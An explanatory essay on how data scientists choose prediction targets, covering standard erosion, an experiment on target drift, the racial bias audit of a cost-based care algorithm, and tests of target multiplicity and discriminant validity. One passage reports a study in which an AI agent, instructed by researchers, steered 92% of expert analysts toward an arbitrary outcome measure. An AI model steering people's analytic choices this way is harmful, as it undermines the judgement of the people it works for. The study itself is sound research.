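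Composing means combining several outcomes into one target. A data scientist who wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students reasoned that test scores show what a student knows, and that any gap between their grades and what those scores would predict reflects effort:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

If students with a certain test score have a grade average of 3.4, a student with the same test score and a 2.9 average gets a work-ethic score of −0.5, meant to indicate a poor work ethic. The data scientist, who also taught first-year students, noticed that those with low work-ethic scores were more willing to copy homework. Students with higher scores were also more likely to stay in college and graduate. This is evidence for the measure, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The formula would also give a low score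 to a student whose grades fell because of a night job or a long illness, either of which would make dropping out more likely without changing what the student knows.

Swapping means replacing one outcome with another. A researcher who wanted to predict health complications in people with diabetes began with heart disease, but it proved hard to predict. The researcher switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood and urine markers already in the data. The new target was controversial because some of the model's inputs were kidney markers that overlapped with the definition of the outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had discovered anything. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but said that a model for use in a clinic would need to meet a stricter standard. In a clinic, a model that predicts only kidney function would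 classify a patient with healthy kidneys and a failing heart as low risk.

Bridging means relying on an easily obtained measure and checking it against a better one wherever the better one exists. The maths tutoring company wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons had helped weak readers, but it had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. A colleague's work suggested that pupils' performance on an early lesson reflected how well they could read. The team trained a neural network to predict test scores from that lesson, checked its predictions at the schools that had scores, and then used it for all the schools. They found that the rewritten lessons helped weak readers a great deal.

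Refining a definition means making small repairs to it. In the veterinary project, a data scientist and a vet read the clinical notes of animals that the current definition of a disease had misclassified. They added a rule, such as one about white blood cell counts, and tried again. They did this 20 or 30 times and accepted that about 10% of cases would still be wrong.

Changing a target doesn't always make it less valid. The vet's corrections brought the definition closer to the disease, and the tutoring company at least compared its convenient measure with a better one. The diabetes researcher changed the target because the old one was hard to predict, and that reason didn't make the new target any more likely to capture what "complications" meant.

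### Why validity bends and a cutoff of 0.7 does not

The data scientist who measured work ethic used an AUC of 0.7 as the threshold for going ahead with a project. An AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.7 means that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one 70% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Several interviewees had firm cutoffs like this for performance but were flexible about validity. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance comes as a single number, while validity depends on several kinds of evidence that are hard to combine. A team can see that its AUC has dropped from 0.72 to 0.68, but it has no similar measure of whether its target has moved away from the construct.

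Reasons to worry less about validity are also easy to find. Interviewees said the stakes were low, or that a change to the user interface would make up for the problem. These can be good reasons. The tutoring company, for example, was only evaluating its own lessons, and its data scientist said university admissions would call for a stricter standard.

Problems arise when a team relaxes its standard several times in a row. Suppose it has three possible targets with AUCs of 0.66, 0.69 and 0.73, each matching the construct slightly less closely than the one before. If the team requires an AUC of at least 0.7, it rejects the two closest matches. Each move to the next target looks like a small compromise, and the team may never compare the last target with the original aim. Guerdan and colleagues call this standard erosion and found signs of it in several projects. The 0.7 threshold is also arbitrary,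 and a badly chosen target can easily pass it, as with a widely used algorithm that predicted health care costs instead of health need.

Practitioners don't always compromise on validity. One interviewee abandoned a model for coeliac disease, despite its good accuracy, because the patients in the data differed too much from the patients it was meant for.

Some researchers propose that teams fix their target before training. Guerdan and colleagues object that this would also prevent useful discoveries, like the tutoring company's reading measure. They prefer that teams set a minimum standard for every criterion at the start and leave the target open. This seems sensible, but someone still has to define a minimum standard for validity, and validity was so flexible because it lacked one. Guerdan and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as a required level of agreement between automated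 essay scores and human experts.

These interviews can't show how often standards erode, because the researchers recruited people from their own professional networks and the participants described their work from memory.

### An experiment on drift

Guo and colleagues directly tested the effect of quick performance figures. Their 48 participants were science and technology students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to real problems. Each imagined working in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, they needed a target for a model that would find students with mental health problems so the university could offer them therapy. In the other, the model would find students whose academic performance had dropped so the university could offer them tutoring.

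For each task, participants could choose from ten yes-or-no survey outcomes. The mental health list ranged from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently washing hands". Participants could use one outcome or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets (10 single outcomes and 45 pairs). When they chose a target, the software immediately trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds. It also estimated the target's relevance to the aim by using a language model to turn descriptions of both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculating how similar they were.

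The researchers compared four interfaces:

- The baseline interface made no recommendations. Participants built targets themselves and saw the sensitivity of each.
- The relevance-first interface ranked all 55 targets by estimated relevance and displayed the relevance scores.
- The performance-first interface ranked them by sensitivity.
- The Pareto interface displayed both scores and put the best compromises at the top. These were the targets that no other target could beat on one score without losing on the other.

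Every participant did both tasks, each with a different interface, so 24 people used each interface. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and interfaces. They told participants that both relevance and sensitivity mattered, but not how to weigh them.

The table gives the differences between the targets people finally chose as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. The last column replaces the language model's relevance scores with scores based on judgements the participants made before choosing a target. A dash means that Guo and colleagues give no effect size.

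| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance, by language model | Relevance, by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-first against Pareto | 1.13 higher | 1.34 lower | 0.84 lower |
| Performance-first against relevance-first | 0.84 higher | 1.33 lower | 0.78 lower |
| Baseline against Pareto | 0.84 higher | 1.16 lower | 0.75 lower |
| Baseline against relevance-first | – | 1.14 lower | – |

The baseline group is the most interesting because it received no recommendations. On average, its members began with highly relevant targets and gradually moved towards ones with higher sensitivity. Guo and colleagues suggest that sensitivity was easier to track because it was shown as a number on the screen and relevance was not. People who could see a relevance score also looked for higher sensitivity, but they mostly kept to targets above a certain relevance.

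The participants' questionnaire answers didn't reflect the difference. They described their final choice as "moderately relevant" with all four interfaces, and reported similar satisfaction and confidence with each. But in the interviews, 18 said that the rankings or recommendation levels had biased their choices, and some had noticed that they weighed relevance and sensitivity differently with different interfaces. One participant using the performance-first interface had already picked a target when some other targets turned out to have higher sensitivity. After seeing the higher scores and thinking more, this person decided that "there's a reason that this could be relevant".

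Choosing a less relevant target isn't necessarily a mistake. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would ideally want a warning 12 hours ahead, but a warning 3 or 6 hours ahead may be more useful because it is more reliable. The better evidence of bias is that people's choices depended on the interface, even though their aim was the same.

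The effect is probably smaller than it appears when measured by the language model's scores. Two of the interfaces showed participants the same scores that the researchers later used to grade the results, so people who followed the display were bound to do well. When measured by the participants' own judgements, the effects shrink by about a third or more, and the difference between the baseline and Pareto groups is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.066). That weakens the case that people drift without any recommendations, but the effect of ranking targets by performance remains. Neither measure is very precise, since even people agreed only moderately about which targets were relevant.

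The researchers also built the conflict between relevance and sensitivity into the tasks. For mental health, they picked a set of outcomes in which the more relevant ones were harder to predict. They couldn't find a similar set for academic performance, so they reused the mental health data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the outcome that was hardest to predict. The experiment therefore shows what people do when the two goals conflict, but not how often that happens in real projects. The participants were also students, and an experienced doctor or school administrator might be less willing to give up a relevant target.

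### When a language model proposes the target

Data scientists now often ask a language model to write the whole analysis and choose its target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems in which past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes.

For example, a child-welfare worker deciding whether to investigate a report needs to know how likely the child is to come to harm without an investigation. But the agency's records include children whom it investigated and helped. Suppose the agency investigated 50 out of 100 similar children, and 5 of them later came to harm, compared with 20 of the 50 it did not investigate. A model trained on all 100 would estimate the risk at 25%, although the risk without an investigation is 40%. The 25% figure estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome Y for children with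 features X. The 40% figure estimates E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation.

A simple remedy is to train only on the children whom the agency left alone. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the agency's decision and the outcome, and if the agency left alone at least some children of every kind.

Without a hint, the models mostly predicted the outcome column as they found it. The six older models never made this correction in the child-welfare and health care tasks. The five newer ones made it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health care responses, but in 78% of responses to a task about employment. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the newer models acknowledged the problem in their written explanation but didn't fix it in the code. They were able to fix it, since they almost always wrote suitable code once the prompt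 explained how decisions affect outcomes. When the prompt also spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, all the models together succeeded 99 to 100% of the time.

An analyst could correct this, but may not. Zhang and Coston cite a recent Anthropic study in which researchers told an AI agent to favour a randomly chosen outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts working with the agent chose that measure.

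### Does the concept come first?

Casacuberta and colleagues assume that a team always has some idea of its key concept. This is hard to test, because an observer can read an idea into almost any target. Their further claim, that the idea drives the team's decisions, is easier to test. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, everyone working on a task had the same aim, but the interface still changed which target they chose. Whatever the students understood by a mental health problem, it did not settle their choice of target, and a sensitivity score could still change it.

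Concepts still influence the choice of target. CarCorp never stopped judging leads by their value to dealers. The work-ethic formula came directly from a theory of what effort is, and the students with the baseline interface started with relevant targets before drifting away from them. It seems most likely that a team's concept determines where it starts looking and what it would refuse to consider, and that the team often chooses among the remaining options by convenience. The team may then adjust its concept to fit the target, like the CarCorp analyst who came to see the problem as separating low credit scores.

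Casacuberta and colleagues expect that a team that quoted the World Health Organization's definition of health would find it unusable and instead use whatever data could stand in for it. They also concede that the reasons a team gives for its decisions may not be the real ones, but argue that a reason invented afterwards can still show whether a decision is acceptable to other people.

That answer is sound but incomplete. A good justification is no worse for coming late, but one written at the end can leave out what the team gave up. The diabetes researcher could truthfully write that "complications" meant loss of kidney function and explain why kidneys matter. But unless the researcher had also kept a record of rejected targets, a reader wouldn't learn that heart disease was the original target and was dropped because it was hard to predict.

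## Checking a target: health care costs used to measure health needs

A hospital that buys a finished model usually has no record of the targets its maker rejected, but it can still check the chosen target if it has data on the label and on something closer to the construct. The best-known check of this kind is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The researchers had information that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicts and the patients' later health. The paper doesn't name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells to hospitals.

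### Stating the aim and finding the label

The extra care is a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

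The stated aim was to find patients with complex health needs. Two of the researchers later co-wrote a guide to auditing, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021). It advises auditors to write down an "ideal target" before touching any data, and to base it on the decision that the algorithm informs. The auditor then has to find the actual target, which can be surprisingly difficult. In the playbook's scenario, the head of a hospital team calls its software a "risk engine" and says that it predicts risk. The auditor learns what "risk" means only by reading the developer's promotional material.

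In the real case, the label was each patient's total medical spending over the coming year. The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race.

### Testing the score against costs and against health

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all of them insured, using records from 2013 to 2015. They tested calibration, the property that among people with the same score, the average outcome matches that score. To compare two groups, an auditor can check whether

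E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the score and E[Y | R, Black] is the average outcome among Black patients with that score. The answer depends on what the auditor uses for Y.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

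The algorithm passes when Y is cost, because the two groups' costs differ by less than 5%. An auditor who tested only this label would miss that the algorithm fails when Y is the number of chronic conditions. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

Laboratory results also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse blood sugar control, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier studies that the difference in blood pressure implies a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the difference in blood sugar implies a 30% difference. These results make it less likely that the finding only reflects how doctors record diagnoses.

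Anyone with the data can repeat the test. The auditor sorts patients into bands by score, averages the ideal target for each group within each band, and plots one line per group. If the lines separate near the hospital's cutoff score, the groups have different average needs at the same score.

### Why equal costs went with unequal illness

Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 on average, against 1.20), but their average costs were only 12% higher ($8,442 a year, against $7,540). Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. When the researchers held the specific illnesses constant instead of the number, the difference was $1,144.

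If each additional condition added $1,800 to a patient's yearly costs, a Black patient would need one more condition than a White patient to reach the same cost, and therefore the same score. A more accurate cost model would reproduce this difference more faithfully. Leaving race out of the features doesn't help, because the difference is in the label. This is label bias, a gap between proxy and construct that differs systematically between groups.

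The gap exists because an insurer's records show the care that people received, and some people who need care don't get it. Even insured patients may lack a car, time off work or child care. Relations with doctors matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Black patients also had lower costs than White patients for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The hospital's data can't show how much each cause contributes, but an auditor can see without knowing this that cost is a biased measure of need.

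### Retraining on other labels

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. None used race as an input, and they differed only in the label they were trained to predict. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The first three columns of figures show the share of each outcome accounted for by the patients with the top 3% of scores.

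| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as similar, which slightly overstates how well the conditions model did. Its top group accounted for about a quarter less of total costs than the costs model's top group, a loss that would matter to a hospital concerned only with total costs. However, it also accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness and almost as much of the avoidable cost.

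The better evidence for the new label is that it selected sicker people. A higher share of Black patients isn't an improvement in itself. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) warn that equalizing selection rates can harm every group if the groups differ in risk.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that figure comes from a simulation, not from retraining. The researchers started with the patients whom the original algorithm placed above the 97th percentile, of whom 17.7% were Black. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally sick. The simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so it measures how much the original ranking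 differed from a ranking by illness. The 26.7% came from a model that used only the information available at the time.

### How much the doctors corrected

Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. The objection is reasonable because most patients with high scores did not enter the programme automatically. If doctors noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested, they could have made up for the bias.

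The hospital's enrolment records show little sign of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated choosing patients at random with the same spread of scores, and 18.3% of those were Black. The difference is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

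The people who enrolled were also no sicker than a randomly chosen group would have been. They had 3.3% of the active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random group and 6.4% for the group predicted to have the most conditions. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that aren't in the data, such as knowing who would answer a nurse's calls. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, for example by excluding people in nursing homes. But a hospital can't assume that a doctor's involvement will correct a bad target.

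### The case for predicting cost

The maker had reasons for using cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the hospital was responsible for some of its patients' costs under its contracts with insurers. The patients with the highest future costs plausibly offer the most room for savings. Insurers also record costs carefully, in one unit, for every patient. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

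Some developers want to predict cost itself. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a proxy for need from those who want to identify expensive patients to reduce total spending. UnitedHealth Group defended its product on similar grounds, saying that the researchers had confirmed it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That would be a complete defence for a hospital forecasting next year's budget, because the hospital needs to know future cost.

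Total cost is a poor basis for choosing whom to help, even if the hospital's only aim is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs. The top group chosen by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for a larger share of those costs than the top group chosen by the model trained on total costs (21.5% against 18.7%). It also included more chronic illness and more Black patients.

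Avoidable cost is also a distorted measure, because people who can't easily see a doctor may end up in an emergency room, so the label partly measures poor access to care. That may be an advantage for this programme, since much of what it offers is better access, but it would be an error in a model meant to estimate how severe somebody's disease is.

### Is the number of conditions a good measure of need?

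The audit used chronic conditions to judge costs, so an auditor should also check how well chronic conditions measure health needs. A condition appears in the records only if a patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this in their playbook and add that even blood pressure readings exist only for people who come in for care. They consider these measures much less biased than costs and recommend using several together.

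If Black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap is larger than 4.8 against 3.8, and the audit's conclusion still holds. Missed diagnoses matter more when the count becomes the new label, because a model trained on diagnoses will give a low score to a very sick person whom no doctor has examined.

One of the playbook's partner organisations faced this problem when it wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual approach is to train a model on everyone, which treats people without a blood sugar test as if their blood sugar were normal. The partner instead trained its model only on people who had taken the test, used it to score the others, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest scores. Early results suggested that the model was finding more people of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

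A count also gives every condition the same weight. The hospital's list includes an underactive thyroid, which a daily pill often controls, and heart failure, which can kill within a few years. The apnea-hypopnea index has the same weakness.

Counting conditions also treats health as the absence of disease, much as Boorse does. A team that defined health as the ability to live a decent life would want to know whether the patient can cook, get to the pharmacy or call on a relative for help. Two people with the same four diagnoses could differ on all these points, and a care management nurse would probably be more useful to the one who lives alone. Changing the label to chronic conditions made the target a better measure of need in one sense of the word, but didn't settle which sense the programme should use.

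### What changed afterwards

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the bias was also measured in terms of health. Still, the manufacturer kept the same features and training process, so the experiment shows that changing the label alone can remove most of the disparity.

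Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include such a change in a future version of the product. This was only a plan, so a hospital would still need to ask which label its version uses. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth Group's *Removing race from kidney care equation* (2021) describes a company working group that reviews clinical algorithms for bias, and announces support for a kidney equation that leaves out race. Removing race as an input would not have changed the cost algorithm, which never used it.

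*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same problem in a nationally representative survey. Among the tenth of patients with the highest spending, Black patients were in worse health than White patients, and models trained on the survey to predict high spending had the same bias. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Healthcare software algorithms inadvertently infuse racism into care* (2020) summarises an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which found similar problems with several algorithms in hospitals around the country.

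A hospital that can't change the label may be able to improve a cost model by giving it less information. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic data that imitates the original hospital's records. One used all 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size the researchers tried, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions and selected more Black patients.

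Past spending reflects access to care as well as illness. If two people are equally ill today and one spent more last year, that person probably sees doctors more easily and will spend more next year too. Using past spending to predict cost therefore makes the prediction more accurate but a worse guide to need.

It may also explain why some cost models pass an audit. The actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its own models, which use diagnoses to predict the costs of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and found no indication of racial bias. As the vendor, Milliman has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found.

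Maryland uses a model with a different target. It predicts whether a Medicare patient will have an avoidable hospital stay or emergency visit, and gives primary care practices new scores every month. The Hilltop Institute's *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (2024) reports no meaningful bias by race or sex. Hilltop both built and tested the model, so an independent audit would be stronger evidence. The tool is still in use, and Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues updated its documentation, *Risk score specifications and codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models*, in March 2026.

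### Need is different from benefit

Even with a perfect measure of need, hospitals might enrol the wrong patients in the programme. They want to enrol those who will benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the approach assumes these are the patients with the greatest needs. Let Y(0) be the number of days a patient would spend in hospital without the programme and Y(1) the number with it. For a patient with features X, a simple measure of need is E[Y(0) | X], while the expected benefit is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X].

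Suppose a woman with advanced heart failure would spend 10 days in hospital without the programme and 9 with it. A man with badly controlled diabetes would spend 5 days without it and 2 with it. She has the greater need, but he would benefit more. If his treatment cost more than hers, a model that predicts costs would rank him first, as a ranking by benefit would, but only because of his higher costs.

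The Maryland programme shows that the difference matters in practice. The Hilltop Institute's *Maryland Primary Care Program (MDPCP) Pre-AH Risk Score Specifications and Codebook* (2019) cites research on care coordination for patients at high risk of going into hospital. The coordination reduced avoidable hospital stays among people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but not among people on Medicare, the group Maryland's model ranks. Hilltop tried to address this by predicting only events that better care might prevent, which should bring the target closer to benefit. But the programme may still fail to prevent events that are preventable in principle.

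Estimating benefit directly requires comparing similar people with and without the programme, ideally after assigning places at random. Coots and colleagues favour judging algorithms by what they do for patients, but their review also describes a risk in using benefit as the target. One model for lung cancer screening predicts how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly because of poverty and where they live, so the model may predict a smaller benefit for them even if the scan is equally good at finding their cancers. A hospital that switched its target from need to benefit would have to decide whether a patient's shorter life expectancy should count against them.

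## Comparing several possible targets before choosing one

Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on three labels, and each model ranked a different mix of patients highest. The percentages they report describe groups, so they don't show how many individual patients would gain or lose a place if the hospital changed the label. Before choosing a target, a hospital can find this out by training a model on each candidate and comparing the patients the models select.

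### Ten patients and three places

Suppose a hospital's care programme has three places for ten patients, A to J. The hospital trains one model to predict costs and another to predict illness, then puts both sets of predictions on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures in the table are invented.

| Patient | Cost score | Illness score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
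| C | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| F | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| G, H, I and J | 4 or less | 4 or less | 4 or less |

Ranking by cost selects patients A, B and C, while ranking by illness selects B, D and E. If the hospital switches from cost to illness, D and E replace A and C. This replaces two of the three patients first chosen and changes four of the ten decisions.

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) turns counts like these into a measure called top-κ ambiguity, where κ (kappa) is the number of places. One version is the share of the patients first chosen who could lose their place, here 2/3 or 67%. The other is the share of all patients whose decision could change, here 4/10 or 40%. Both versions keep the number of places fixed, since otherwise two models could appear to disagree only because one selects more people.

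The hospital doesn't have to choose a single target. An index model takes a weighted average of several predictions:

index score = α × cost score + (1 − α) × illness score

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1. Public agencies already combine predictions this way. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which ranks homeless people for housing services, adds up three predictions about the coming year: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits.

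With α = 0.5, the hospital's index model picks B, F and D. Patient F comes fourth in both of the original rankings, so comparing only those rankings would not show that F could get a place. The decisions about A, C, D, E and F depend on the weight α. B gets a place at every weight, and G, H, I and J never do. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call cases where the decision never changes stable points, and argue that stability is a strong justification for a decision.

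The strength of that justification depends on which targets are compared. Total costs, avoidable costs and diagnosed conditions all come from records of medical care, so a sick person who never sees a doctor would miss out no matter how the three are weighted.

### Separating the target from the model

Two models can disagree about a patient even if they predict the same target. To see how much the choice of target matters, Watson-Daniels and colleagues also measured the disagreement among good models of one target.

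They start with the most accurate model for that target, h₀, and choose a tolerance, ε. The set of near-optimal models then contains every model h for which

L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε

where L is the model's total error on the data. If the best model's error is 100 and the tolerance is 5, every model with an error of 105 or less belongs to the set. Researchers call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For each patient, an optimisation program searches the set for the model that ranks that patient highest or lowest. If the patient has a place under the best model but loses it under another model in the set, or the reverse, the decision is "flippable".

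The researchers applied this to the public version of the hospital's data, which imitates the original records. Ambiguity within a single target rose with the tolerance, then levelled off at slightly above 2% for total costs and just above 1% for chronic conditions. When they varied the weights on all three targets, ambiguity was nearly 5%. They conclude that the choice of target can matter considerably more than the choice among good models of one target.

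The size of that difference is uncertain. The paper refers to ambiguity divided by the number of places for the single targets, but divided by the number of all patients for the combined targets. In the ten-patient example, these versions give 67% and 40% for the same switch, so the 2% and 5% may not be directly comparable. The researchers also used linear models and only part of the data to keep the computation manageable.

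Other choices can matter as much as the target. *Data as a Lever* (2025) found that changing only how missing values were filled in could shift ambiguity from 14% to 24%.

Many decisions in the health data did not depend on the target. When the programme had room for the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every set of weights. But the racial mix of the selected patients was sensitive to the target, as in the original study.

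Watson-Daniels and colleagues then searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. These were 5% on total costs, 95% on chronic conditions and zero on avoidable costs. They call this the "best of both worlds" because the hospital can keep separate predictions for its budget and still allocate places more equally. But an index with 95% of its weight on one target is almost the same as that target alone. Searching for weights that favour one group also adds an aim that the hospital would have to defend.

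Ambiguity can be high even when none of the models is wrong. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that there are often more qualified people than places. If six patients would benefit equally from three places, two models could choose entirely different people and both be right. The hospital would still owe the three patients it didn't choose an explanation of why it used one target rather than another.

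### Testing for a target that the model should not predict

When a team compares rankings, it treats every candidate target as acceptable. Sometimes the team also knows what its model must not predict. For example, a law school that wants to predict academic success doesn't want a model that mainly identifies white applicants. A researcher developing a test for depression doesn't want one that mainly detects chronic pain, since the two conditions may need different treatment.

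*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts permissible proxies better than an impermissible one, as it should. A permissible proxy is a recorded outcome that could reasonably stand in for the construct, such as law school grades. An impermissible proxy would be wrong or useless as a target, such as race, or chronic pain in the depression example.

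The test compares losses, which are penalties for bad predictions. One common choice is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave it 90%, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave it 10%, the loss is 2.30. A model has loss discriminance if

average loss on the impermissible proxy > average loss on each permissible proxy

The model may predict race, the impermissible proxy, to some extent, because race and grades may be correlated for historical reasons. It fails the definition only if it predicts race at least as well as it predicts one of the permissible outcomes.

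The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the permissible and impermissible proxies, and list all the models to test.
2. Using data set aside for this purpose, fit a curve for each outcome that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome. The same score can then give a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance that the applicant is white. This step is a form of calibration called Platt scaling.
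3. On fresh data, calculate each person's loss for every outcome.
4. With one permissible proxy, subtract its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, and test whether the differences tend to be positive. With several, rank the losses within each person and average the impermissible proxy's ranks. Then shuffle the losses among the outcomes many times to see how often chance produces an average rank as high.
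5. If such a result would be rare for a model that lacked loss discriminance, conclude that the model has it. Otherwise, treat the result as inconclusive. A team that runs several tests has to use a stricter threshold, because each test is another chance to pass by luck.

#### Law school admissions

Coston applied the test to data from the US Law School Admission Council. The models used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. One model was an ordinary logistic regression, and another was trained with a method meant to remove information about race.

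The table gives each model's AUC, where 0.5 means guessing.

| Outcome | Ordinary model | Model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Cumulative grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model passed the test for gender. Of the four outcomes compared, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7% of applicants and the best predicted for 2.4%. Both the ordinary model and the model trained to hide race failed the test for race. With the ordinary model, race was the best predicted outcome for 91% of applicants.

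Without calibration, both models would have passed for race. Coston argues that calibration is necessary because the raw scores were predictions of grades, so they could be far from the race labels and still contain much information about race. She also intends calibration to prevent differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison.

Comparing targets by log loss may introduce a distortion of its own. The data record 93% of the applicants as white. A model that gave every applicant a 93% probability of being white would have an average log loss of about 0.25. A model that gave every applicant a 50% probability of having grades above the median would have a loss of 0.69. Race would seem much easier to predict than grades, although neither model used any information about individual applicants.

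One of Coston's additional checks suggests this matters in practice. She tested the ordinary model with high family income as the impermissible proxy. Only about 8% of applicants were in the top income category, and the model's AUC for income was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The model still failed the test, with a lower loss on income than on grades for 92% of applicants.

The ordinary model's AUC for race is 0.89, much higher than for any permissible outcome. This supports the test's conclusion about race, because AUC doesn't depend on how common a group is. The evidence against the model trained to hide race is weaker. It predicted race about as well as it predicted the bar exam, and it may have failed the test largely because such a high share of applicants were white. A team using the test should therefore report the AUCs too, and be careful when one outcome is much rarer than another.

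#### Reoffending

Coston also tested COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The permissible proxy was arrest within two years. The two impermissible proxies were being Black and being under 25. A court would learn little from a score that only identified young people.

COMPAS failed the test for age by a wide margin. Its AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25, so it separated younger defendants from older ones almost as well as it separated re-arrested defendants from the rest. Under-25s were a minority of the defendants, which may have made the test harder to pass.

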